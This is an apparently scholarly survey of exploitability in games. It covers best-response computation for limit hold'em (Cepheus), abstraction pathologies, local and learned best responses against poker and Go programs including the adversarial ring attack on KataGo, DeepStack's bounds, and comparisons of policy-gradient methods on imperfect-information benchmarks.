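This property of the average connects regret to exploitability. Let σᵗ be the pair of strategies in round t. Player 1's average regret is

R₁ = max over σ₁′ of (1/T) Σₜ u₁(σ₁′, σ₂ᵗ) − (1/T) Σₜ u₁(σᵗ).

Facing each of player 2's past strategies in turn earns the same on average as facing σ̄₂, so the first term is the best-response payoff against σ̄₂. The same argument for player 2 gives

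R₁ = max over σ₁′ of u₁(σ₁′, σ̄₂) − (1/T) Σₜ u₁(σᵗ)

R₂ = max over σ₂′ of u₂(σ̄₁, σ₂′) − (1/T) Σₜ u₂(σᵗ).

In a zero-sum game the last terms cancel when the two lines are added, which leaves

R₁ + R₂ = max over σ₁′ of u₁(σ₁′, σ̄₂) + max over σ₂′ of u₂(σ̄₁, σ₂′) = NashConv(σ̄).

The exploitability of the average strategies is therefore half the sum of the two players' average regrets. If each player's average regret is at most ε, the exploitability is also at most ε, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating.

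The theoretical bound on regret is far too loose to certify a strategy for hold'em. With about 10^13 information sets and the 1,579 rounds that Cepheus ran, the general formula allows a regret hundreds of billions of times larger than the range of payoffs. The researchers therefore had to compute a best response to the strategy to learn how good it was.

### Computing an exact best response

An algorithm can compute a best response to a fixed poker strategy in one pass through the game tree, which contains every possible deal and sequence of bets. On the way down, it tracks the probability that the opponent holds each hand and has played it this way. Where play ends, it multiplies these probabilities by the payoffs and sums the results. On the way back up, it takes the value of the best action where the responding player acts, and sums the values of the branches where the opponent acts or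 cards are dealt.

The best response must choose the same action throughout an information set. In the Kuhn example with the bluffing opponent, it calls with the queen, for a value of −0.5. A player who could see the opponent's card would fold to the king and call the jack, for −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Choosing the best action separately in each state would give the responder this impossible advantage and overstate the exploitability.

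The obvious version of this method visits every state. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, put the number at 9.17 × 10^17, using a different count of states, and calculated that visiting them all would take ten years at three billion states per second. They made the calculation feasible with four changes:

- The algorithm walks a tree of public events (bets and shared cards) and handles all of a player's possible hands together, up to 1,326 of them. It then looks up the opponent's strategy once instead of once per hand, which Johanson and colleagues estimate made the calculation 110 times faster.
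- At a showdown, only the ranking of hands matters. The algorithm sorts the hands and moves through them from weakest to strongest, keeping totals for the opponent's weaker and stronger hands, with a correction for cards that both players can't hold at once. This is 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair.
- Deals that differ only by a swap of suits need just one calculation, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller.
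- The tree splits into 24,570 parts that separate processors can solve at the same time.

Each part takes about 4.5 minutes, so the whole computation takes 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors. The result is exact apart from rounding error. Two simple strategies provide a check. A player who always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, so the exploitability must be 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average, which matches the program's result. The program's figure for a player who always raises, 3,697.69, matched an independent calculation posted by a member of a poker forum.

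### How exploitable earlier programs were

Until then, researchers had compared poker programs mainly by playing them against each other, and the best programs seemed close in strength. Exact best responses showed that some were far easier to exploit than others. Figures from here on are in thousandths of a big blind per hand unless stated otherwise. Johanson and colleagues tested programs from a 2010 competition. The top-ranked of these, Rockhopper, had an exploitability of 300. One version of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's program, lost to Rockhopper by 3 but had an exploitability of 135. PULPO, which won the part of the competition that rewarded total winnings, had an exploitability of 399. For comparison, professional players aim to win about 50 from weaker opponents.

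In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended version of the *Science* article, Bowling, Burch and colleagues matched older programs against Cepheus.

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
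| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

Hyperborean 2009 was almost twice as exploitable as Polaris 2008 but lost slightly less to Cepheus. An equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, so a program can have large ones and lose little to it. Losses in ordinary matches rarely come near the worst case, and Johanson and colleagues think it unlikely that an opponent could win even the 135 available against Hyperborean without knowing its complete strategy in advance.

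### Abstraction and overfitting

The earlier programs were exploitable largely because their designers could not solve the full game. They solved a simplified version, called an abstraction, and used its solution in the real game. Zinkevich and colleagues, for example, sorted the private hands into ten groups of equal size by expected strength, then split each group into ten again at each later stage. A player in the simplified game can't tell apart hands in the same group. This left 5.73 × 10^7 information sets, and two billion rounds of CFR reduced exploitability within the simplified game to 2.2. A real opponent could win more than this, since they can distinguish all the hands.

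Solving a simplified game more exactly can make the strategy worse in the full game. Johanson and colleagues ran CFR on two abstractions of equal size and measured exploitability in the full game at intervals. It fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily, although exploitability within the abstractions kept falling. They compared this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

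Adding detail to the simplified game can also make the resulting strategy more exploitable. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses a, b, c or d, and the table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
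| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the row player chooses B with probability p, the expected payoffs against columns a, b, c and d are 7, 2 + 8p, 8 − 3p and 6p. In the full game, the best choice is p = 8/9, which guarantees 5.33. Without c and d, any p of at least 5/8 guarantees 7 and is an equilibrium strategy. In the full game these strategies guarantee between 3.75 and 5.33, so their exploitability is at most 1.58. Putting c back makes the smaller game more realistic but leaves p = 6/11 as the only equilibrium strategy. It gets only 3.27 against d, so its exploitability is 2.06. The row player chooses A more often to do better against c, but A is the worse choice against d, which the smaller game leaves out.

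The same thing happens in Leduc hold'em. Waugh and colleagues solved a version in which neither player could tell a jack from a queen before the shared card appeared, and the resulting strategy for the first player had an exploitability of 272 thousandths of the smaller bet. When both players could tell all three ranks apart, it rose to 360. The solver might have found a poor equilibrium of the more detailed game, so Waugh and colleagues also computed the least exploitable one, which still had an exploitability of 358.

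They proved that adding detail to the player's side of a simplified game never raises exploitability if the opponent has the full game. But representing one side of hold'em in full takes a great deal of computation. CFR-BR, in the table above, shows the benefit of giving the opponent the full game. It used the same simplified game as Hyperborean 2011 but searched for the strategy with the lowest exploitability in the real game, which cut exploitability from 106 to 37.

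Waugh and colleagues expected such problems to be common in larger poker games too, but Johanson and colleagues found that larger abstractions lowered exploitability in limit hold'em for all four methods they tried. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, also found that finer groupings of the cards in a 256-card version of Kuhn poker generally gave less exploitable strategies, though not when they grouped the cards at random. More detail is usually an improvement if the groups make strategic sense, but confirming this in a particular case requires computing a best response in the full game.

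### The 2015 computation

Cepheus solved the whole game without abstraction, apart from merging equivalent suits, which loses nothing. Ordinary CFR would have needed 262 terabytes to store its regrets and average strategy, and far too much computing time. Tammelin's variant, CFR+, made the computation practical. It resets negative regret totals to zero after every round, so an action that has done badly can return as soon as it becomes useful. In the Kuhn example, folding would start the second round at 0 instead of −0.125 and end it at 0.5, against 0.125 for calling. The player would then fold four fifths of the time instead of three quarters.

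CFR+ also updates the whole game in every round instead of a random sample, updates the two players in turn, and gives later rounds more weight in the average. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) compared CFR and CFR+ on ten random matrix games with 1,000 actions per player. CFR took 510 rounds to reach an exploitability of 0.001, and CFR+ took 83. The paper also proved that CFR+ has the same worst-case regret bound as CFR, so the proof doesn't explain why CFR+ is so much faster in practice.

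To save space, the researchers rounded the stored numbers to integers and arranged similar hands next to each other so the data would compress better. The computation used 10.9 terabytes of disk space on 200 machines with 24 cores each. Each round took about an hour, and 1,579 rounds took 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single core.

The final strategy is the one from the last round of CFR+. The average strategy was more exploitable, so it was discarded. The regret theorem covers only the average, and nobody has proved that the last strategy of CFR+ must approach an equilibrium in a game like this. The certificate holds despite the missing proof and the rounding, because the best-response calculation takes the finished strategy as given.

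The calculation also bounds the value of the game. Cepheus wins at least 87.7 per hand on average against any opponent when it is the dealer, and loses at most 89.7 when it is not. The value for the dealer therefore lies between these two numbers, which proves that the dealer has the advantage. The width of this interval, about 2, is the NashConv.

### The lifetime-of-play criterion

Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved because 0.986 is below a threshold that they derived from the length of a human life. They imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and who always makes the best response to Cepheus. That is about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard error of

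5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds.

To conclude with 95% confidence that the strategy is beatable, a player must average winnings at least 1.64 standard errors above zero, or 0.00105 big blinds per game, which the researchers rounded to a threshold of 0.001. A perfect opponent would win about 2.4 big blinds a day from Cepheus on average, but luck would typically move the day's result by about 245 big blinds in either direction.

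The criterion is weaker than it may sound. Over one lifetime of play, an edge of 0.986 is about 1.5 standard errors, so the perfect opponent would finish ahead about 94% of the time, and the winnings would pass the 95% test about 46% of the time. Playing for four and a half lifetimes would raise the chance of passing to 95%.

The threshold also depends on choices unrelated to the strategy. Requiring 99% confidence would raise it to about 1.5, and a faster player would lower it. Computers can play far more than 61 million hands, and they can reduce luck by playing every deal twice with the seats swapped. In the matches against Cepheus, this method gave margins of error of about 2.6 after two million hands, compared with the 6.9 expected from a standard deviation of 5 big blinds. If the method worked equally well for a perfect opponent, a lifetime's worth of hands would almost always reveal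 the edge.

None of this weakens the guarantee that no opponent can win more than 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average over the two seats. But Cepheus isn't an exact equilibrium, and "essentially solved" is a judgement about what size of error matters. The figure also leaves some questions about correct play open. For example, Cepheus calls instead of raising as its first action only 0.06% of the time, and Bowling and colleagues take this as strong support for the conventional advice always to raise or fold there. An exploitability of 0.986 is compatible with an exact equilibrium that never calls there, but also with one that calls with a few hands for a tiny gain.

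## No-limit hold'em and Go: testing strategies when no exact best response can be computed

Limit hold'em was small enough for a computer to go through the whole game and find the best response to Cepheus. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the version that programs play in competitions has more than 10^160 decision points. Go has about 10^170. Nobody can compute an exact best response in games of this size, so researchers build the most profitable opponent they can and see how much it wins.

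An opponent's average winnings against a program are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, because no opponent wins more on average than a best response. If an opponent wins 100 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a long match, with the players alternating seats so that neither benefits from position, the program's exploitability is at least that much. If the opponent breaks even or loses, the result gives no useful lower bound, since exploitability is never negative and a better opponent may exist.

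An upper bound on exploitability must hold against every possible opponent, so establishing one requires a best-response calculation over the whole game, as was done for Cepheus, or a mathematical proof.

### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced such an opponent, local best response (LBR), which takes little computation. LBR has access to the tested program's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each possible hand, but not to the program's cards. It starts by treating all possible hands as equally likely and updates these probabilities after every action. If the program always raises with a pair of aces but raises only a tenth of the time with some weak hand, a raise makes the aces ten times more likely relative to the weak hand than before.

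To choose an action, LBR assumes that the program may fold at once but that otherwise nobody will bet again. Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, there is no bet to match, and LBR's cards have a 40% chance of winning against the program's likely hands. Checking (staying in without betting) is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. If LBR bets 10 instead, the program might fold 60% of the time and call with its better hands, against which LBR wins only 25% of the time. The bet is worth

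0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5,

so LBR bets.

These estimates can be wrong because players keep betting, but they affect only which action LBR picks. Its winnings come from playing real hands by the rules, so a bad estimate can make LBR win less, but LBR can never win more on average than a best response would.

Lisý and Bowling tested how far LBR falls short of the best response by playing it against a program that always calls, with 200 big blinds per player. The best response is to wait for the last shared card and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above 50%. The chance is that high in half the hands, and the bet wins three quarters of those, for an average of 200 × 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won only 34 because it bets everything as soon as its chance passes 50%, even if later cards could lower that chance. When they made it check or call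 in the first two betting rounds, it won 49.

They then tested programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives LBR's winnings, again in thousandths of a big blind per hand. "Full Cards" is a program built for comparison that plays with stacks of 100 big blinds. LBR could fold or call in every setting, and the column headings list the bets it could also make.

| Program | No bets | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | Pot-sized or all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
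|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | 1,607 | −536 | 2,403 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The three competition programs lose more than four times as much to local best response (LBR). Yet two of them, Slumbot and Act1, had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where every match among the top three was decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

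Every entry in a row is a valid lower bound, so the largest is the tightest. The differences within a row show how much LBR's result depends on its settings. Giving LBR more options can even reduce its winnings, because it makes large bets early and weak hands fold before they have put much money in the pot. The results don't show which program is the most exploitable. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition and lost more to LBR, but LBR's winnings are only lower bounds, so a better opponent might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot.

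Most of the winnings come from the grouping of different hands in a simplified game, a flaw described in the section on limit hold'em. LBR won thousands with only pot-sized and all-in bets. The programs' simplified games almost always include those bets, so the losses must come from the grouping of cards. Full Cards groups no cards, but its simplified game has only those two bets. Against an opponent limited to the same bets, a full best response wins just 90. When an opponent bets any other amount, Full Cards has to respond as if the bet were one of those two, and LBR then wins 2,403. LBR lost 536 to Full Cards when it used only pot-sized and all-in bets, so that test alone would have missed this weakness.

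### LBR against DeepStack

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a poker program that works out its strategy for each situation during play. The program beat 33 professional players by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands, or 486 after a correction for luck. This is almost ten times the 50 that professionals aim for.

LBR lost to DeepStack in all four settings tested, by between 383 and 775. One setting concentrated LBR's bets in the second betting round, where DeepStack depends most on a neural network's estimates. Against Full Cards, a program with no card grouping, LBR lost in two of the four settings but won 2,403 and 1,008 in the other two. DeepStack's better result makes sense because it starts each calculation from the actual cards and bets, and never has to treat an opponent's bet as a different one.

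The test still leaves DeepStack's exploitability unknown. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't prove DeepStack flawless, and conclude that finding any flaws would take a more sophisticated search. LBR looks only one action ahead, and a patient opponent that sets traps over several rounds might do much better. Strictly, the results are consistent with any exploitability from 0 to 200,000, where 200,000 means losing a full stack every hand.

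### Learned best responses

LBR assumes that betting stops after the next action, which makes sense only in poker. *Approximate exploitability* replaces this assumption with a neural network that learns how good each situation is. Once the tested program's strategy is fixed, its opponent faces an ordinary decision problem, so reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error, can search for a solution.

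The algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, plays many simulated games from the current situation before choosing an action:

- It draws the program's hidden cards with exactly the probabilities that its past actions imply.
- It plays on from there, taking the program's moves from the program's own strategy and favouring moves of its own that have done well or that it has rarely tried.
- When it reaches a new situation, it uses the network's estimate of the final result and updates the record of each move on the way.

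The network then trains on the moves the search preferred and on the game results. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and four more to train the network.

The researchers first tested the method in limit hold'em, where they knew the exact answer. The results against three simple strategies, summed over the two seats, were as follows.

| Strategy | Exact best response | Learned response | LBR |
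|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
| Random actions | 8,800 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

The learned response did much better than LBR against random play and about as well otherwise. In seven small games with hidden information, it achieved between 94.9% and 99.9% of the available gain against approximate equilibrium strategies. The closer a strategy is to equilibrium, the less there is to gain against it, so small errors become a larger share of the total and the method becomes less precise.

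The learned response won 1,259 against a reconstruction of Slumbot 2016 in no-limit hold'em. LBR won less than that when it could bet in every round, but more than three times as much, 4,020, when it waited until the last two rounds to bet. So even a successful attack can miss most of a program's exploitability, and some knowledge of poker helped more here than a large amount of computing.

How quickly a learned response improves is also informative. In Leduc hold'em, always folding has an exploitability of 1, and an approximate equilibrium strategy from a short run of CFR+ has almost the same, 1.01. The learner needed much longer to exploit the CFR+ strategy, so an opponent with little time to practise would find it much harder to beat.

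The researchers also tested two Go agents that were trained by AlphaZero's method of self-play and differed only in how they learned to judge positions. The first won 23% of its games against the second, but the learned response won about 20% of its games against the first and 40% against the second, so the weaker agent looked harder to exploit. However, neither of the response's win rates proves anything about exploitability, because a copy of the agent would do better, winning half its games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an opponent that wins a share w of its games earns 2w − 1 on average, which is negative for both win rates.

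Training in stages produced much stronger responses. The learner first faced an agent that ran one simulation per move, then 10, and so on up to the normal 800. The learner's win rate reached about 90%, although neither agent had changed.

### KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo is competitive with top professionals without any search, and that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans.

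The researchers trained adversaries specifically to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries learned only from their own moves and, while searching, used KataGo's network to predict its replies. They could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights. As in the AlphaZero experiment, training began against weaker versions of KataGo with little search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass while behind under the computer scoring rules, then passed too, which ended the game. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After KataGo was given a rule against passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

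Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched version. It lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's network evaluates such rings incorrectly, and usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and its training took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits and 72% of 50 with ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

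At 4,096 visits, KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least 2 × 0.973 − 1, or about 0.95, if each side plays both colours equally often. The maximum is 1, so this lower bound leaves little uncertainty about the true value.

The adversary loses to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from its games and used it without a computer's help. The researcher won more than 90% of their games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

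### Defences against the attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved networks, after which it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

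Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In the second, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other's latest version for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. If KataGo misjudged large rings because it looked at them piece by piece, the new network might have judged them correctly.

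None of the three stopped new attacks. The table gives the best adversary's win rate and the lower bound on exploitability that follows from it, again assuming that the players alternate colours. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 4,096 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
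| 2022 network | 10 million | 72% | 0.44 |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% | 0 |
| December 2023, same defence | 4,096 | 65% | 0.30 |
| December 2023, same defence | 65,536 | 27% | 0 |
| May 2024, same defence | 65,536 | 56% | 0.12 |
| After nine rounds against an adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 0 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 0.56 |

The zeros don't mean that these versions are safe. A player who loses to amateurs but wins 42% of games against a superhuman program has clearly found a flaw, and a better-trained adversary might win most of the time. Tseng and colleagues used a different adversary that had trained for longer, so the rise from 47% to 65% between May and December 2023 doesn't mean that KataGo got worse.

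The defences did make attacks harder. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the nine-round version, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network with a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones and so revive one of the adversary's dead groups. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but was less effective against more search.

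KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, pointed out that the new attacks on the nine-round version and on the vision transformer still capture a ring of stones, and suspected that the exact variant matters little. The defences therefore failed mainly against new versions of the old attack. Tseng and colleagues see this as a failure to generalise, since people who learn to recognise the ring can defend against all the variants. They suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, because it appears in both types of network.

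The latest network in these tests dates from May 2024. We can infer little from its win rate about versions trained since, because a lower bound on exploitability applies only to the exact strategy that lost. A later network might no longer have this weakness, but only a new attack on it could show whether that is so.

### Playing strength and exploitability

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single scale of playing strength can rank them all. Playing strength is an average over the opponents a program meets, whereas exploitability depends on the worst opponent it could meet. A program can therefore improve against every opponent it has seen without becoming less exploitable.

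Training by self-play widens the difference. Some idealised forms of self-play approach an equilibrium in theory, but a program that plays only against copies of itself seldom meets the positions that a very different opponent would create. Strong play may even hide the problem, since an opponent has to play badly by normal standards to get KataGo to form its ring.

*Approximate exploitability* treats playing strength and exploitability as complementary measures, and suggests giving worst cases less weight when opponents have little access to the program and can't probe it for weaknesses. The Go results weaken that suggestion. The expert who beat KataGo learned from the adversary's games. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. So a person can develop an attack on a public program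 and use it on a private one.

Exploitability alone isn't a good way to compare Go programs, because all existing programs are probably close to the maximum of 1. One losing mistake is enough for a perfect player to win, so perfect play would probably beat every program almost every time. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure how much computing an attacker needs. KataGo's defences helped in some respects, since attackers needed more training for each gain in win rate, but successful attacks still took a small fraction of the computing used to train KataGo.

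Recent research still relies heavily on win rates. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write search programs and ranked them in tournaments against 15 established methods in more than 400 environments. Because a program can score well against a fixed opponent by exploiting its flaws, they regularly replaced the opponent during development with the best program so far. This makes the opponents stronger, but KataGo also trained against ever stronger versions of itself and still kept its weakness.

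### Upper bounds and search during play

A theorem gives an upper bound on DeepStack's exploitability. The program keeps no complete strategy. Each time it acts, it solves the rest of the hand again from the current situation. This could be risky because a new strategy that looks good from there might give the opponent more than the earlier strategy would have, and an opponent who expected this could steer the game there on purpose.

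To prevent this, DeepStack stores the probability that it holds each hand, given how it has played, and a limit on how much the new strategy may let the opponent win with each hand they might hold. These limits come from the previous calculation, so DeepStack needs no information about how the opponent actually plays.

Solving to the end of the hand would take too long, so DeepStack looks a few actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate what each hand is worth from there. Moravčík and colleagues proved that if these estimates are always off by less than ε, and the program runs T rounds of CFR at each decision, its exploitability is below

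k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Better estimates and longer calculations therefore bring the strategy as close to equilibrium as desired.

The theorem doesn't bound the exploitability of the program that played the professionals. DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes so that it can act within seconds, and Moravčík and colleagues note that this breaks the theorem's conditions. The condition on ε is also hard to check, because it requires a limit on the networks' error in every situation that might come up, whereas they measured the average error on randomly generated situations.

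Later programs also search during play with guarantees of this kind, and researchers in 2026 were still working on simpler ways to obtain them. Programs are often tested against Slumbot, but LBR wins thousands of milli-big-blinds per hand from Slumbot, so beating it by a large margin is weak evidence of low exploitability.

In smaller games, a program can compute an upper bound on its own exploitability before it plays. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) applies this to programs that try to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes, which usually makes them exploitable too. Against the rock-heavy mix (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper wins 0.25 a round but has an exploitability of 1. Playing paper in 10% of rounds and the equilibrium strategy in the rest wins only 0.025 a round, but limits the exploitability to 0.1.

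The program first builds a model of the opponent. It then solves a version of the game in which the opponent follows the model with probability p and plays freely otherwise. A higher p exploits the model more but protects less against an opponent who departs from it. For each candidate strategy, the program computes how much an exact best response would win in the original game and subtracts the value an opponent could expect against equilibrium play. After a correction for error in that reference value, the result is the most the strategy could lose relative to equilibrium. The program can then choose a strategy whose possible loss stays within a set limit.

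The bound covers only the exact strategy that the program checked, so the program does not change that strategy afterwards, even to remove very unlikely actions. Such a check would also be a useful safeguard for a no-limit hold'em program, but each one requires computing a best response over the whole game.

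## Benchmark games for neural agents: exploitability as a score and as a training target

Attacks on Go and no-limit hold'em programs give only lower bounds on their exploitability. Small poker games allow exact scores, but they are a poor test of neural networks. Leduc hold'em has only 936 information sets (288 after merging suits), so each one comes up thousands of times in training and a network can memorise a strategy. In a large game, the network must also play well in situations that did not come up in training. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote programs that compute exact best responses for five games of intermediate size.

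Four of the games are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex played on a three-by-three board, where players can't see each other's pieces. In Hex, one player tries to connect the top of the board to the bottom, and the other the left side to the right. A player who picks an occupied cell must choose another, except in the "abrupt" versions, where the player loses the turn. The fifth game is liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. Players take turns raising a claim about how many of the four dice show a certain face, until one challenges the other's claim.

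| Game | Information sets | Value for the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so exploitability lies between 0 and 1. The abrupt Hex game has 29 billion states, but the program stores each player's possible action sequences instead of the whole game tree, and it calculates exploitability exactly in 30 to 90 seconds.

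Dark Hex has a value of 1, meaning that the first player can always win. The second player always loses to perfect play, so the exploitability of a pair of strategies depends only on the first player's strategy and equals the share of games that a best-responding second player would win against it.

### Seven learning methods compared

The simplest way to train a network for such games is self-play with a policy gradient method, which makes an action more likely when it does better than the policy's average. But self-play can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that mostly plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Many researchers therefore distrusted this approach and instead built neural versions of algorithms with convergence proofs.

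Rudolph and colleagues suspected that well-tuned policy gradient methods would do at least as well. They tested three (PPO, PPG and MMD) against four other methods: NFSP, based on fictitious play; PSRO, which grows a set of strategies; ESCHER, based on CFR, the regret method behind Cepheus; and R-NaD, developed for the board game Stratego.

The three policy gradient methods have the same basic ingredients, which are easiest to see in MMD. Its next policy is the π that maximises

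E[q(A)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ),

where q(A) is the value of an action A drawn from π, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term favours actions that earn more. The second keeps π close to a fixed policy ρ, usually one that chooses at random, and the third limits how far π can move from the current policy πₜ. The second term counteracts the circling, because it pulls the policy back towards mixing its actions.

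The researchers tried 50 settings of each method in each game, with three random seeds per setting. They then reran the five best settings with ten new seeds, so that a lucky first run could not decide the result. In total, the 7,000 runs of ten million steps each took 345,000 hours of processor time.

The three policy gradient methods performed best, with roughly equal results. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive, and PSRO rarely was, although PSRO found exact equilibria of dark Hex in some runs. Rudolph and colleagues also played the trained agents against each other and found a similar ranking.

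These results support policy gradient methods, but Rudolph and colleagues don't claim they are conclusive. Four of the five games are much alike, and the comparison included only one method from each older family, although PSRO alone has dozens of variants. The tuning also somewhat favoured the policy gradient methods, because each search started from default settings, and their default weight on randomness came from earlier work that had found it effective in games of this kind. Preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods would keep improving beyond ten million steps, so their ranking might change with longer training.

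Some theory supports these results. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that a policy gradient method in self-play can approach an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game modified to give players a bonus for randomness. The guarantee covers the best policy produced during training, which need not be the last.

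The three-action game from the section on matrix games, with payoffs of 1, 0.999 and 0 for A, B and C, shows the effect of the bonus. If the bonus is 0.1 times the entropy of the strategy (a standard measure of randomness), the best strategy plays each action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/0.1). It chooses A about half the time, B almost as often, and C about twice in 100,000 rounds. In the original game, switching to A would gain only 0.0005, although the strategy is 0.5 away from the equilibrium.

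### Noise from random play

Randomness also makes learning slower. A policy gradient method has to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average play from the same position. Most versions of PPO do this with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which relies on a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each position. GAE adds up the temporal-difference errors over the rest of the game, where each error is the reward plus the estimated value of the next position minus that of the current one. Later errors usually count for less.

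Fan and Farina use matching pennies to show the problem. Player 1 picks heads or tails, and player 2 then picks without seeing the choice. Player 1 wins 1 if the two match and loses 1 otherwise. In equilibrium both players choose at random, so heads has an advantage of exactly 0. After player 1 picks heads, the position is worth 0 until player 2's choice makes it a win or a loss. When GAE gives full weight to later changes in value, it includes this one, so it estimates the advantage of heads at +1 in half the games and −1 in the other half. The average is correct, but the noise remains even if the critic is perfect. In many problems with a single decision-maker, the noise fades as the policy settles on the best actions, but here it persists because equilibrium play stays random.

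Fan and Farina's remedy, Q-boosting, uses a critic that estimates the value of every action in a position. Each surprise is the difference between what follows an action and the critic's value for that action, with the value of the next position averaged over its possible actions. If player 2 picks heads after player 1 has done so, the critic's estimate is +1 and the result is +1, so the surprise and the estimated advantage are both 0. An imperfect critic introduces errors, but Fan and Farina prove that Q-boosting with a sufficiently accurate critic has a smaller mean squared error than GAE with a perfect one.

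In liar's dice and the two abrupt games, a version of PPO with this change had exploitability more than 15% lower than any of four tuned policy gradient methods, and it used about 5% more computation. The tuned methods also did better than in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, so the earlier search had not found the best settings even for the methods that performed best. Training with GAE still works, but less efficiently.

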